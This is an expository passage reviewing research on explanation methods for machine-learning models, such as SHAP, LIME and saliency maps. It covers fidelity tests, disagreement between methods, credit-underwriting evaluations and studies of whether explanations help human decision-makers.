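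For a ranking of ten features, a ρ of 0.8 means that features are typically about two places from their true positions, and a ρ of 0.3 means between three and four places. The ρ between two random orderings of ten features varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1/3. A bank normally has only one data set, and a ρ of 0.3 from a single run would be hard to distinguish from chance.

These results are limited because Cickovic and Serafino compared the explanations with the coefficients that generated the data, not with what the fitted models used. Suppose only income affects default, but the debt ratio is correlated with income. A random forest usually considers only some of the features at each split, so it will sometimes split on the debt ratio when income is not among them. A faithful explanation of that forest must give the debt ratio some importance, which would count as an error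 in the simulation.

Cickovic and Serafino attribute the fall in agreement to the explanation methods, which they say assume independent features. Linear regression can help test this because, with 50,000 rows, it should recover the true coefficients closely. If the noise and the features all have a standard deviation of 1, each coefficient has a standard error of about 0.004 when the features are independent. This rises only to 0.009 for a feature that is 75% predictable from the others. For a linear model with equally spread features, marginal SHAP, partial dependence and permutation importance all rank features by the size of their coefficients, however correlated the features are. Correlation alone therefore can't change those three rankings in a well-fitted linear regression. For the forests, boosted models and networks, the simulation can't show whether agreement fell because of the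 explanations, because the models rely on substitutes for the true drivers, or both.

### True to the data or true to the model

An explanation is true to the model if it correctly describes what the fitted model computes. It is true to the data if it correctly describes how the features relate to the outcome in the population the data came from. The forest that splits on the debt ratio shows how an explanation can be true to one but not the other. A refused applicant needs an explanation that is true to the model, while an economist who wants to know what causes defaults needs one that is true to the data. The simulation is strong evidence that these methods, as ordinarily used, do not reliably produce explanations that are true to the data.

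Researchers often overlook the difference between explaining a model and explaining the data. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* examined 150 business research papers that used SHAP or LIME, 109 of them in leading journals. In 42% of the papers, the researchers drew conclusions about the data from explanations of a model, for example by inferring from a feature's positive SHAP values that it raised customer satisfaction.

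The same study tested such conclusions on 100 artificial data sets with 3 to 100 features. The conditions were close to ideal, since the features were independent, the true relationship was linear and the outcomes contained no noise. The models classified 82% to 99% of the test cases correctly. Yet on data sets with more than 20 features, SHAP values had the same sign as the true coefficient slightly less than half the time, and LIME values only slightly more than half the time.

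This result is expected for SHAP, because in a linear model a feature's SHAP value has the opposite sign to its coefficient for anyone whose value for that feature is below average. If half the population is below average, even exact SHAP values for a perfect model will match the coefficient's sign only half the time. The researchers corrected for this by dividing each SHAP value by the difference between the feature's value and its average. In their simulated loan data, this raised the mean rank agreement with the true coefficients from about 0 to about 0.6. LIME's poor score is more worrying, because its coefficients are supposed to estimate slopes and the researchers had switched off the binning that distorts them.

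The researchers explained three neural networks trained on the loan data. The networks' ability to rank good applicants above bad ones ranged from 0.60 to 0.99, where 0.5 is chance. Explanations of the better networks agreed more closely with the true coefficients, but even at 0.99 some features had the wrong sign. The researchers recommend using explanations to suggest hypotheses about the data, and testing those hypotheses by other means.

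### Does the explanation depend on the model at all?

An explanation that is true to the model should change when the model does. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) applies this principle in two tests of saliency maps, which explain an image classifier by highlighting the pixels that mattered.

The first test replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, either one layer at a time or cumulatively, and compared the maps before and after. For a linear model f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so new weights give a new explanation. The second test trained a network on images with shuffled labels, which had no real relation to the images, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

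According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the methods fully passed both tests. Most of the others produced similar maps of a handwritten zero whether the network had learned from real labels or random ones. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM among the methods that failed, though both had scored well on other measures. Their maps resembled the object in the picture, so they looked convincing even when the network could do no better than guess.

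A map can also stay somewhat similar after randomisation when the explanation is correct. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes a bird whose outline remained visible after randomisation when the method multiplied the gradient by the input. Suppose a linear model has weights (1, 1) and the input is (10, 0.1). The product is (10, 0.1). With random weights of (0.5, −2), it becomes (5, −0.2), and the first feature still dominates because its value is so large. Both products are the correct contributions of each feature to the output. SHAP values for a linear model behave in the same way, since an applicant with an extremely low income will get a large attribution for income under almost any weights.

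Passing these tests also proves little. For the linear model, a method that returned (w₂, w₁) would change whenever the weights did, but it would assign each feature the other's effect. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* therefore treats the tests as a bare minimum, and later researchers have used them that way. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends them to networks that locate objects in a picture, and *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) reports that its new method passes the weight test. The tests are less useful for LIME and KernelSHAP, which work directly from the model's outputs and so are almost certain to depend on it.

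### Changing the features that a tool names

The largest public test of explanation tools on credit models came from FinRegLab, a non-profit research centre, and Stanford's business school. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner and Spiess (2023) report tests of tools from seven companies and of open-source versions of SHAP, LIME and permutation importance. They used US credit bureau records on about 650,000 credit card applicants. Their models included a logistic regression with 44 features, and an XGBoost model and a neural network with 652 features each.

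For the main test, Blattner and Spiess selected 3,000 applicants whose predicted risk of default exceeded 10%, which they treated as the threshold for refusal. Each tool had to identify four features that drove each refusal. Since nobody knew the correct four, Blattner and Spiess checked the answers in two ways.

- In the nearest-neighbour test, they looked for another applicant with very similar values on the four named features. If those features really drove the refusal, the model should usually refuse the neighbour too.
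- In the perturbation test, they changed the four features and ran the model again. They moved each numerical feature by one standard deviation in the direction expected to reduce risk, without leaving the range seen in the data. They flipped yes-or-no features and gave each categorical feature another value at random. If the tool had named important features, the predicted risk should fall.

As a benchmark, the tests were repeated with four randomly chosen features. The perturbation test had a second benchmark, the four features most closely correlated with the named ones. The table gives average results for tools that picked the features with the largest positive SHAP values, for tools based on LIME, and for random features.

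| Model and tool | Neighbours approved (lower is better) | Change in predicted risk, percentage points | Refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex models, SHAP | 4% | −4 | 13% |
| Complex models, LIME | 28% | +1 | 3% |
| Complex models, random | 33% | 0 | 2% |
| Logistic regression, SHAP | 9% | −7 | 9% |
| Logistic regression, LIME | 18% | −12 | 16% |
| Logistic regression, random | 27% | +1 | 2% |

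On the complex models, these SHAP tools clearly beat LIME, which did little better than random features. Part of the gap may come from how the tools chose their four features. Two of the three LIME tools ranked features by absolute value, so they could pick a feature that had counted in the applicant's favour. Two other SHAP tools also ranked by absolute value, and between 15% and 24% of their neighbours were approved, much closer to LIME's result. A lender using SHAP to explain refusals should therefore take into account whether each feature counted for or against the applicant.

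The random benchmark was also fairly easy to beat. Flipping yes-or-no features regardless of direction makes some changes cancel out. For the benchmark features, Blattner and Spiess took the direction of change from local SHAP values. As in the earlier linear credit score example, these values may not show which way to move a feature. The comparison with closely correlated features is more demanding in one respect, because those features carry much of the same information. The SHAP tools in the table beat the correlated features every time.

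Even the best tools changed the predictions only slightly. On the complex models, the perturbation test reversed at most 15% of refusals. A model with 652 features can rely on so many of them that no four account for much of a refusal.

Blattner and Spiess ran a similar perturbation test on global explanations, for which each tool listed the ten features that mattered most across all applicants. SHAP-based tools beat both benchmarks in 14 of 16 cases. Permutation-importance tools did well on the logistic regression, but only one of three beat the benchmarks on each complex model.

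### Grouping correlated features

A logistic regression may have one feature for missed mortgage payments, while a complex model has separate features for payments 30, 60 and 90 days late. Suppose each of the three late-payment features adds 4 points to an applicant's risk score and low income adds 7. Income then comes first in a list that ranks features individually, even though the late-payment features together add 12 points.

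Grouping features by type can also reduce disagreement between tools. In global explanations of the complex models, pairs of SHAP tools shared an average of 2.7 of their ten features. When Blattner and Spiess counted features as matching if they described the same type of information, such as loan balances or credit limits, the average rose to 8.0. Some of these matches would occur by chance because there were only 14 types. If the unshared features had fallen at random into 14 equally common types, the average would have risen to only about 5. Most of the agreement above that level probably arose because the tools selected different features with similar content.

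The gain was much smaller for single refusals. On the complex models, the SHAP tools that kept the signs shared 1.8 of four features before grouping and 2.25 afterwards. The same calculation gives about 2.1 by chance, so grouping by type did not resolve most of these disagreements. Correlations offer some further support. The features that these tools listed in the same position had an average correlation of 0.45, compared with 0.17 for random pairs, but the average for the LIME tools was only 0.13.

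A lender can calculate a group's attribution by adding up the SHAP values of its features, or by treating the group as a single player and switching all its features together. The two results can differ. For f = x₁ × x₂ × x₃, with a case at (1, 1, 1) and a baseline of zeros, each feature gets 1/3, so x₁ and x₂ add up to 2/3. If x₁ and x₂ form one player, that player and x₃ are both necessary for a nonzero output, so each gets 1/2. A lender should state which calculation it used.

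Cickovic and Serafino also recommend reporting results for groups of features, such as credit behaviour or demographics, although their simulation did not test this. They warn that finding sensible groups among many correlated features can become a research task in itself. They think conditional SHAP is too difficult to scale for routine use, as is a causal version of SHAP that needs a map of which features affect which. Grouping also makes an explanation harder for the applicant to act on, because "credit behaviour" is less specific than "a payment 90 days late".

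### From reasons for refusal to something useful

Tools that were good at identifying the reasons for a refusal did not necessarily help the applicant get approved later. Blattner and Spiess asked the companies for changes, ideally no more than four, that each refused applicant could make within a year. They then ran the models on the changed applications.

| Model | Average number of changes | Applicants approved afterwards | Changes outside the range seen in a year |
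|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 8 | 80% | 27% |
| Simple neural network | 7 | 66% | 32% |
| XGBoost | 62 | 36% | 25% |
| Complex neural network | 137 | 27% | 43% |

The most successful tool for XGBoost got 98% of applicants approved, but it proposed an average of 235 changes to each application. For about a third of the refused applicants, the proposed changes involved none of the features in the four reasons that the same company's tool had given for the refusal. Many of the applicants were far above the 10% threshold, so these figures may understate how well the tools would work for people who narrowly missed approval.

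Explanations were also of limited use for making models fairer. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, a workshop paper from the same project, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2022) had companies name the features most responsible for differences between racial groups. Dropping those features did not significantly improve fairness, and it made the predictions considerably less accurate. A retrained model can instead use other features that are correlated with the dropped ones. Automated searches that optimised accuracy and fairness together found better models without first explaining the old one.

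FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) concludes that no tool performed best across all three regulatory tasks: explaining refusals, managing discrimination and managing model risk. SHAP-based tools usually had the highest fidelity, but some of them failed, and high fidelity was not enough for every task. The results cannot guide a choice between today's products, because the tests date from 2022 and 2023 and the report disguises which company produced which result.

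### Why fidelity scores conflict

Although both tests are meant to measure fidelity, in the table of refusals the SHAP tools did better than LIME on the logistic regression by the nearest-neighbour test and worse by the perturbation test. This is probably because the tests favour different features. Suppose the log-odds of default rise by 3 per standard deviation of feature A and by 1 per standard deviation of feature B, and an applicant is 0.1 standard deviations above average on A and 2 above on B. SHAP attributes 0.3 to A and 2 to B, so it ranks B first, and other applicants with a similarly high B share the same disadvantage. But the perturbation test moves each feature by one standard deviation, which changes the log-odds by 3 for A and 1 for B, so it favours A.

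*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that three standard scores can each rank a different explanation of the same output highest.

- Infidelity measures how far the attributions are from the changes in output they are supposed to predict. Here, the changes come from removing one feature at a time.
- Sufficiency measures how much of the output disappears when only the top features remain.
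- Comprehensiveness measures how much of the output disappears when someone removes the top features and keeps the rest.

Their example has four features and an output of 20. Removing the features one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The output is 1 with only features 1 and 2, 7 with only 2 and 3, 6 with only 3 and 4, and 5 with only 1 and 4. The table gives the scores of three possible explanations, with sufficiency and comprehensiveness based on the top two features of each.

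| Attributions to features 1 to 4 | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The first explanation perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single feature. But when only its top two features are kept, the output is only 1, so it has the worst sufficiency score. The scores differ because removing one feature, removing two and keeping two are different changes to the input, not because of measurement error.

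Some scores also favour certain methods by design. Sarpong and Commey point out that one measure of faithfulness only checks for completeness. SHAP and integrated gradients pass automatically, so a perfect score does not show whether their individual attributions are useful.

The result of a removal test also depends on the value that replaces the removed feature. Suppose a linear credit score rises by 2 points per £1,000 of income and falls by 1 point per £1,000 of debt. An applicant earns £30,000 and owes £40,000, while the averages are £38,000 and £10,000. Resetting income to its average changes the score by 16 points and resetting debt changes it by 30, so an explanation that ranks debt first passes the test. Resetting each to zero changes the score by 60 points for income and 40 for debt, so the same explanation fails. Deletion and insertion are two common tests that remove or restore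 features in order of importance and track the output. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that which attribution method scores best on these tests depends heavily on the replacement value.

Newer benchmarks still involve these choices. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) includes a faithfulness score, from −1 to 1, calculated by altering features and comparing the change in prediction with their attributions, so the result can also depend on how the features are altered. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) measured faithfulness across many models from a Rashomon set, which reduces the risk that one unusual model decides the result. Its rank-based scores averaged 0.63 and 0.71 on California house prices, but only 0.29 and 0.31 on wine quality, where the 11 chemical features are correlated. Random attributions scored about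 0. Unlike the Bank of England simulation, this test compares explanations with the models themselves, so its results suggest that correlated features may also make explanations less faithful to the model. They cannot establish this, because there are only two data sets and they differ in many other ways.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that no single score is correct for every purpose, because a "faithful" explanation can mean different things. A list of reasons for refusing a loan might mean that the refusal depended on the listed features, or that those features were enough to produce it. The researchers propose that evaluators first decide which meaning to test, then choose which changes to the input would test it and how to combine the results. For example, a lender that tells applicants they were refused because they compared badly with approved customers should replace the listed features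 with approved customers' values rather than zeros.

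## Disagreement between methods and what users make of explanations

Data scientists who run several explanation methods on the same prediction often get conflicting answers. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies who used methods such as LIME and SHAP daily. Twenty-two said they almost always applied more than one method to a prediction, and 21 had often encountered conflicting explanations.

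All but one of the interviewees thought values from different methods weren't directly comparable, because LIME reports the coefficients of a linear model while SHAP reports shares of the output. But the interviewees expected the methods to name the same main features, usually the first five to ten. Nineteen also checked whether each feature counted for or against the outcome, 18 looked at the order of the top features, and 16 compared particular features, such as salary and credit score. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

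### Six measures of agreement

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Suppose two methods explain the same loan refusal, and positive numbers count towards refusal.

| Feature | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Loan size | +9 | −8 |
| Income | +7 | +4 |
| Debt | +5 | +6 |
| Years in job | −2 | −1 |
| Age | +1 | +3 |

The first four measures look only at the top features, ranked by size regardless of sign. Here we use the top three.

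- Feature agreement is the share of top features that the two lists have in common. Both lists contain loan size, income and debt, so the score is 1.
- Rank agreement is the share that also have the same position. Only loan size does, so the score is 1/3.
- Sign agreement is the share that appear in both lists with the same sign. Income and debt do, so the score is 2/3.
- Signed rank agreement requires the same position and the same sign. No feature has both, so the score is 0.

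The other two measures, rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement, are computed on any set of features the user chooses. Rank correlation is Spearman's ρ. Across all five features, the two methods rank four of them one place apart, so ρ = 1 − 6 × 4 / (5 × 24) = 0.8. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order, here 8 out of 10.

The same two explanations therefore score anywhere from 0 to 1, depending on the measure. The disagreement about loan size probably matters most to the applicant, and only the two measures that use signs detect it.

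The scores also need comparing with chance. One of the data sets in the study had seven features, and the researchers compared each method's top five. Two random lists of five out of seven share 3.6 features on average, which gives a feature agreement of 0.71, while their average rank agreement is only 0.14. Feature agreement would therefore look much higher than rank agreement on that data set even if the methods' rankings were unrelated.

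### How much the methods disagreed

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, and the gradient multiplied by the input. They tested these methods on news sentences, photographs and two tables, one describing 4,937 criminal defendants with seven features and the other describing 1,000 German loan applicants with 20. On the tables, they trained a logistic regression, a neural network, a random forest and a gradient-boosted model. They drew enough samples for each method's explanations to stabilize, so random variation between runs can't explain much of the disagreement.

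For the neural network trained on the defendant data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on several defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on the loan data. Disagreement for the neural networks was similar to that for the logistic regressions or stronger, which suggests that it may increase with model complexity.

The gradient methods fell into two groups that disagreed strongly with each other. The plain gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed closely with the gradient multiplied by the input. Both groups can be right, as Han and colleagues' theorem about neighbourhoods suggests, because the first two methods measure slopes near the case and the other two measure contributions to the output.

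On the news sentences, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 for the top 11 words. On the photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP, which both switch patches of the image on and off, had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which score individual pixels, had a correlation of 0.001. Krishna and colleagues suggest that agreement depends on whether the features are patches or pixels, but they compared different methods for patches and for pixels, so the methods themselves could also explain the contrast.

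Later researchers have found disagreement within a single method too. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which studies flood detection from radar images, reports that the occlusion method can highlight different parts of a picture when the user changes the size of the grey square that covers each region. The FinRegLab tests of credit models also showed disagreement between SHAP-based tools.

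Recent papers define disagreement more narrowly. *GRANITE* (2026) counts two explanations as disagreeing only if they describe the same kind of influence at the same level, for example the effect of single features on one prediction. They must then differ because of how each method replaces missing features or handles interactions between features. Sarpong and Commey propose that users check four things in order:

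1. Do both methods explain the same output, using the same features?
2. Do they use the same baseline and the same rule for replacing missing features?
3. How far is each result from a more accurate run with a larger computing budget?
4. If all of these match, do the explanations still differ?

Two methods really disagree only if the answer at the fourth step is "yes". Comparing the plain gradient with KernelSHAP fails at the second step because the gradient has no baseline. By this standard, much of the disagreement measured in 2022 shows that a user who treats the methods as interchangeable will be misled, but not that any method was wrong.

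### How data scientists chose between conflicting answers

Krishna and colleagues then gave an online test to 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from industry. Each saw five pairs of explanations of the neural network's predictions about defendants, and said whether the explanations in each pair agreed and which one they would rely on. In 68% of the responses, participants said the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. The researchers had picked examples with varied levels of agreement, so this figure doesn't estimate how common disagreement is.

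When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time it was an option, and the gradient multiplied by the input only 7.0% of the time. In 33% of cases they based their choice on the method's theory or how recently its paper had appeared, often without referring to the explanation itself. In 32% they preferred the explanation that matched their intuition, and in 23% they said that LIME and SHAP were better for tabular data.

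Choosing an explanation by intuition is risky because it can hide the faults that explanations should reveal. If a medical model relies on the patient's ID number, the faithful explanation will look wrong. Data scientists can also explain away a strange result. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* cites fieldwork by Passi and Jackson (2018) in a corporate data science team, where one member answered concerns about odd feature importances by saying that models don't approach data as humans do. That is true, but someone could give the same answer when the model has a real fault.

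Fourteen participants who had met disagreements in their own work also described how they resolved them. Seven had personal rules, such as using a favourite algorithm or the one with the best documentation. Five had no method, and two would use a measure such as fidelity. The paper's headline figure, that 86% resolved disagreements arbitrarily or didn't know how, therefore refers to 12 people. Measuring fidelity may not settle a disagreement either, because different fidelity scores can favour different explanations.

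### Training a model so that the methods agree

Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, propose changing the model instead of choosing between explanations. Ordinary training minimises prediction error. Their version minimises

(1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × disagreement,

where λ is a setting between 0 and 1. The disagreement term compares the plain gradient with integrated gradients, and falls as their attributions become more closely correlated. It uses both the raw values and the ranks, because two explanations can have nearly identical values in a different order.

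An example shows why this can work. Suppose a network computes f = x₁² + 1.5x₂, the input is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0). The gradient at the input is (2, 1.5), so the gradient method ranks x₁ first. The average gradient along the line from the baseline to the input is (1, 1.5), so integrated gradients ranks x₂ first. If training straightens the curve so that the network computes something like 1.2x₁ + 1.5x₂, both methods rank x₂ first.

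Schwarzschild and colleagues expected their penalty to make networks more linear in this way. They describe integrated gradients as the average gradient along the path, without multiplying by the difference between the input and the baseline. That version always matches the plain gradient on a linear model, whereas the standard version may not.

They tested the method on three tabular datasets, covering bank marketing, California house prices and electricity. On new cases from the house-price data, pairwise rank agreement rose from 87% to 96% between the two methods in the penalty, and from 56% to 79% between SmoothGrad and LIME, neither of which was in the penalty. Random rankings would agree on 50% of pairs, so SmoothGrad and LIME started barely above chance.

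The networks became less accurate as λ increased, but they stayed more accurate than logistic regression on all three data sets. On the electricity data, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. A lender may not need the special training, however, because the researchers found that explanations of ordinary XGBoost models already agreed well on many tabular data sets.

### Whether agreement is evidence of truth

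Schwarzschild and colleagues see agreement between methods as a sanity check and accept that it doesn't by itself make a model more interpretable. If all the methods identify the same features, the choice of method matters less to the recipient of the explanation. That is useful in practice, but agreement doesn't show that the explanation answers the recipient's question.

Methods can agree because they share a limitation. In the earlier bank example, marginal and conditional SHAP both gave all the credit to the customer's savings, even though the savings made no difference to the score.

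*Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites a 2022 benchmark by Saporta and colleagues in which all seven saliency methods did significantly worse than radiologists on chest X-rays. The poor results may be partly due to the model, since a faithful map of a model that relied on the wrong part of the image would also score badly.

Agreement between methods is better evidence for an explanation when the methods could have failed in different ways. Suppose SHAP attributes a loan refusal mainly to debt, and the lender reruns the model with a lower debt and gets an approval. The rerun doesn't depend on SHAP's averaging, so it supports the explanation more than agreement from another method with the same baseline would.

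When independent explanation methods agree about an ordinary model, a developer may learn something about the model. Consensus training, which trains a model so that the methods agree, weakens this evidence further because the agreement then partly reflects the training objective. The explanations may still be more accurate, because a nearly linear model is easier to explain, but a developer would have to test this separately.

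### When the two sides have opposed interests

When two explanations conflict, a developer wants to know which is more useful, but a lender that has refused a loan may prefer the one that is harder to challenge. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that this difference in interests makes explanations of single decisions unsuitable for disputes.

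They argue that a loan applicant can use an explanation to contest a refusal, or to do better next time, only if the explanation is true. But a complicated model has no single true reason for its decision, so several explanations are defensible. The lender chooses among them, knowing that the applicant may use the chosen explanation against the lender. A judge or supervisor can rule out unreasonable explanations but has no correct one to check the rest against.

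The lender first chooses the method. Bordt and colleagues used four methods to explain one income prediction by a boosted-tree model trained on US census data. SHAP gave a large attribution to age, while DiCE, which generates counterfactuals, ranked capital gains first. Counterfactuals give the lender even more options. On the German loan data, a common black-box model had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each applicant.

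The choice of baseline can have the same effect. The linear credit score from the previous section rises by 2 points per £1,000 of income and falls by 1 point per £1,000 of debt. The applicant earns £30,000 and owes £40,000. Compared with all applicants, who average £38,000 of income and £10,000 of debt, SHAP attributes −16 points to income and −30 to debt. If the lender instead compares the applicant only with approved homeowners, who average £50,000 of income and £35,000 of debt, the attributions become −40 and −5. The lender can truthfully give either debt or income as the main reason, and an applicant who sees only one list can't tell that the other exists.

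The lender also chooses the model, and that choice can change the explanation. On a diabetes data set, Bordt and colleagues trained a linear regression and a random forest that agreed on 94% of their predictions, but the SHAP explanations could differ even for patients who got the same prediction from both. For a typical applicant in the loan data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for a boosted-tree model also worked for a logistic regression. Other researchers have shown that people can deliberately build models whose explanations look harmless.

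Bordt and colleagues also doubt that auditing the explanations would help. An examiner must be able to query the model to check an explanation against it. With that access, the examiner can test the decisions directly, for example for discrimination, using data the lender didn't choose.

This last point is convincing for an examiner but doesn't help an applicant, who normally can't query the model and must rely on what the lender provides. A rule that fixed the method, baseline and settings in advance would remove much of the lender's freedom, though the lender would still choose the model. The argument also shows that lenders could select convenient explanations, but offers no evidence of how often they do. Some have reasons not to, such as a long relationship with the customer. Bordt and colleagues similarly note that human experts lose trust over time if their explanations prove wrong,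 but that this incentive disappears in a one-off exchange, which is what many refused applicants get.

None of this applies to developers who examine their own models. They have no reason to deceive themselves, and they can compare several methods and settings. They can treat an explanation as a hypothesis and rerun the model to test it. In the newsgroup example from the first section, LIME's list of words from message headers was useful because it showed the developer where to look. Bordt and colleagues agree that explanations are useful for debugging, scientific discovery and other work where everyone shares a goal.

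### Data scientists who trusted the tools too much

Even with shared goals, developers can misread the explanations. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues observed 11 data scientists at work and surveyed 197 more. The participants used either the SHAP software or a tool for generalised additive models, which add up one curve per feature and so can be read directly. According to *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, many participants had an inaccurate idea of what a SHAP analysis represents, but still used it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment. The same paper cites a 2019 experiment that found no evidence that SHAP helped users judge whether a prediction was correct.

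Non-specialists can make a similar mistake. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (Galinkin, 2022) cites experiments in which people tended to believe an algorithm even when its explanations were wrong or random. Using a simpler model doesn't fully solve the problem. Krishna and colleagues cite work by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which supposedly interpretable models made people less able to detect and correct the model's mistakes.

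Arora and colleagues tested how well people understood a neural network by asking them to edit hotel reviews so that the network became less confident in its classification, while a human reader could still tell whether the review was positive or negative. Galinkin reports that explanations from LIME and integrated gradients gave no additional help. Participants did significantly better when they saw the word weights of a linear model trained to imitate the network's predictions. For this task, a rough description of the whole model was more useful than explanations of individual classifications.

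### Clinicians and a biased model

Explanations should be most valuable when a model is wrong, because they could show the user why its prediction should be ignored. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial with hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states, and published the results in *JAMA* in December 2023. MDedge, a medical news site, reports that 226 clinicians saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone. Each clinician read nine descriptions of hospital patients and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

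Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that a normal model with explanations raised clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over their unaided baseline. This figure combines the effects of the prediction and the explanation. A systematically biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and explanations didn't prevent the drop.

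The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, so the clinicians had the information they needed to notice the problem. The explanations were faithful to a bad model, but they failed to protect patients because the clinicians didn't act on them. The trial used written cases, so it can't show how often clinicians would make the same mistake with real patients.

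Other studies of clinicians have had mixed results. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review from 2026, found that explanations often increased trust in accurate systems and reduced it in error-prone ones, but occasionally made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, another review from 2026, describes an experiment that deliberately varied whether the advice was correct, in which explanations helped clinicians accept correct recommendations and reject incorrect ones. The review also found 11 studies in which clinicians' trust broadly matched the AI's competence, though three of these still showed signs of over-reliance or similar biases.

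### Whether explanations improve decisions

According to the best overall estimate, explanations add little to the accuracy people gain from seeing an AI's prediction. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies in which people classified cases, such as by judging whether a review was genuine. People who saw predictions with explanations outperformed people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76), but they outperformed people who saw only the predictions by 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16), based on about 7,700 participants.

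If participants' accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a gain of 0.09 standard deviations would equal about 0.9 points. Even this may be too high, because the gain was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias but only 0.05, and not statistically significant, in those with a low risk. Without the high-risk studies, the overall gain fell to 0.07, with an interval that just included zero.

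The type of explanation made no clear difference. Feature attributions had a small positive effect of 0.11, compared with 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but these differences could easily be due to chance. Haag notes that the analysis measured only accuracy. It can't show whether explanations help people contest a decision, save time, or find faults in a model.

Trials with medical specialists show that the effect of explanations can vary even between similar tasks. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), AI predictions raised clinicians' average accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%, but adding explanations brought no significant further gain. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% with predictions alone and 82.7% with predictions and explanations,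 an effect of 0.29 standard deviations. With explanations, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The same dermatologists worked under both conditions, so practice could account for some of the gain if the explanations came second. Haag excluded such designs for that reason.

A study of brain scans gave a result closer to the average. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 systematic review, reports that 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% with SmoothGrad maps added, and the last increase wasn't significant. The review rated only eight of its studies, about 16%, as having a low risk of bias. In one of those, 118 people without medical training preferred counterfactual images to LIME for understanding, trust and satisfaction. But higher trust isn't evidence of better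 decisions, as the trial with the biased model showed.

Explanations may help more when people find out whether their decisions were right. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed 74 studies that compared a person working with an AI against whichever of the two did better alone. When people had explanations but no feedback, the pair did worse by 0.31 standard deviations (95% credible interval −0.48 to −0.11). When people had both, the pair did better by 0.30, though the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48 and the estimate rests on only 24 results. Outperforming the better of the two is a harder standard than Haag's, because a person can improve with the AI's help and still do worse than the AI alone.

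The contrast is suggestive, but none of the 74 studies randomly varied whether people got feedback, so the studies that provided it may have differed in other ways. The pattern did hold when the researchers adjusted for several study characteristics. Feedback is also hard to provide in lending. A loan officer may wait years to learn whether a customer defaulted, and never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

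Explanations can only improve a decision if they give people information they weren't already using. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analysed two experiments to measure this. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, and all three types of explanation reliably improved their accuracy. In the other, they judged whether a text was positive or negative, and explanations barely helped because they contained little information that people had missed.

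People are very poor at spotting fake reviews, so an explanation can help more with that task. It may also help just by persuading them to follow an AI that is better at the task than they are. Following the AI would raise accuracy in the experiment, but it would do harm when the AI was wrong.

A lender or hospital could also get more from an AI by keeping its judgment separate from those of staff until the two are combined. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compared a method that combines independent human and AI judgments with one that gives people AI advice and an explanation. The independent method was more accurate in 11 of the 16 experimental conditions, which covered 1,423 people and 50,390 decisions. It did worse only on the fake-review task, where people working alone were right just 51.1% of the time and so had little to contribute.

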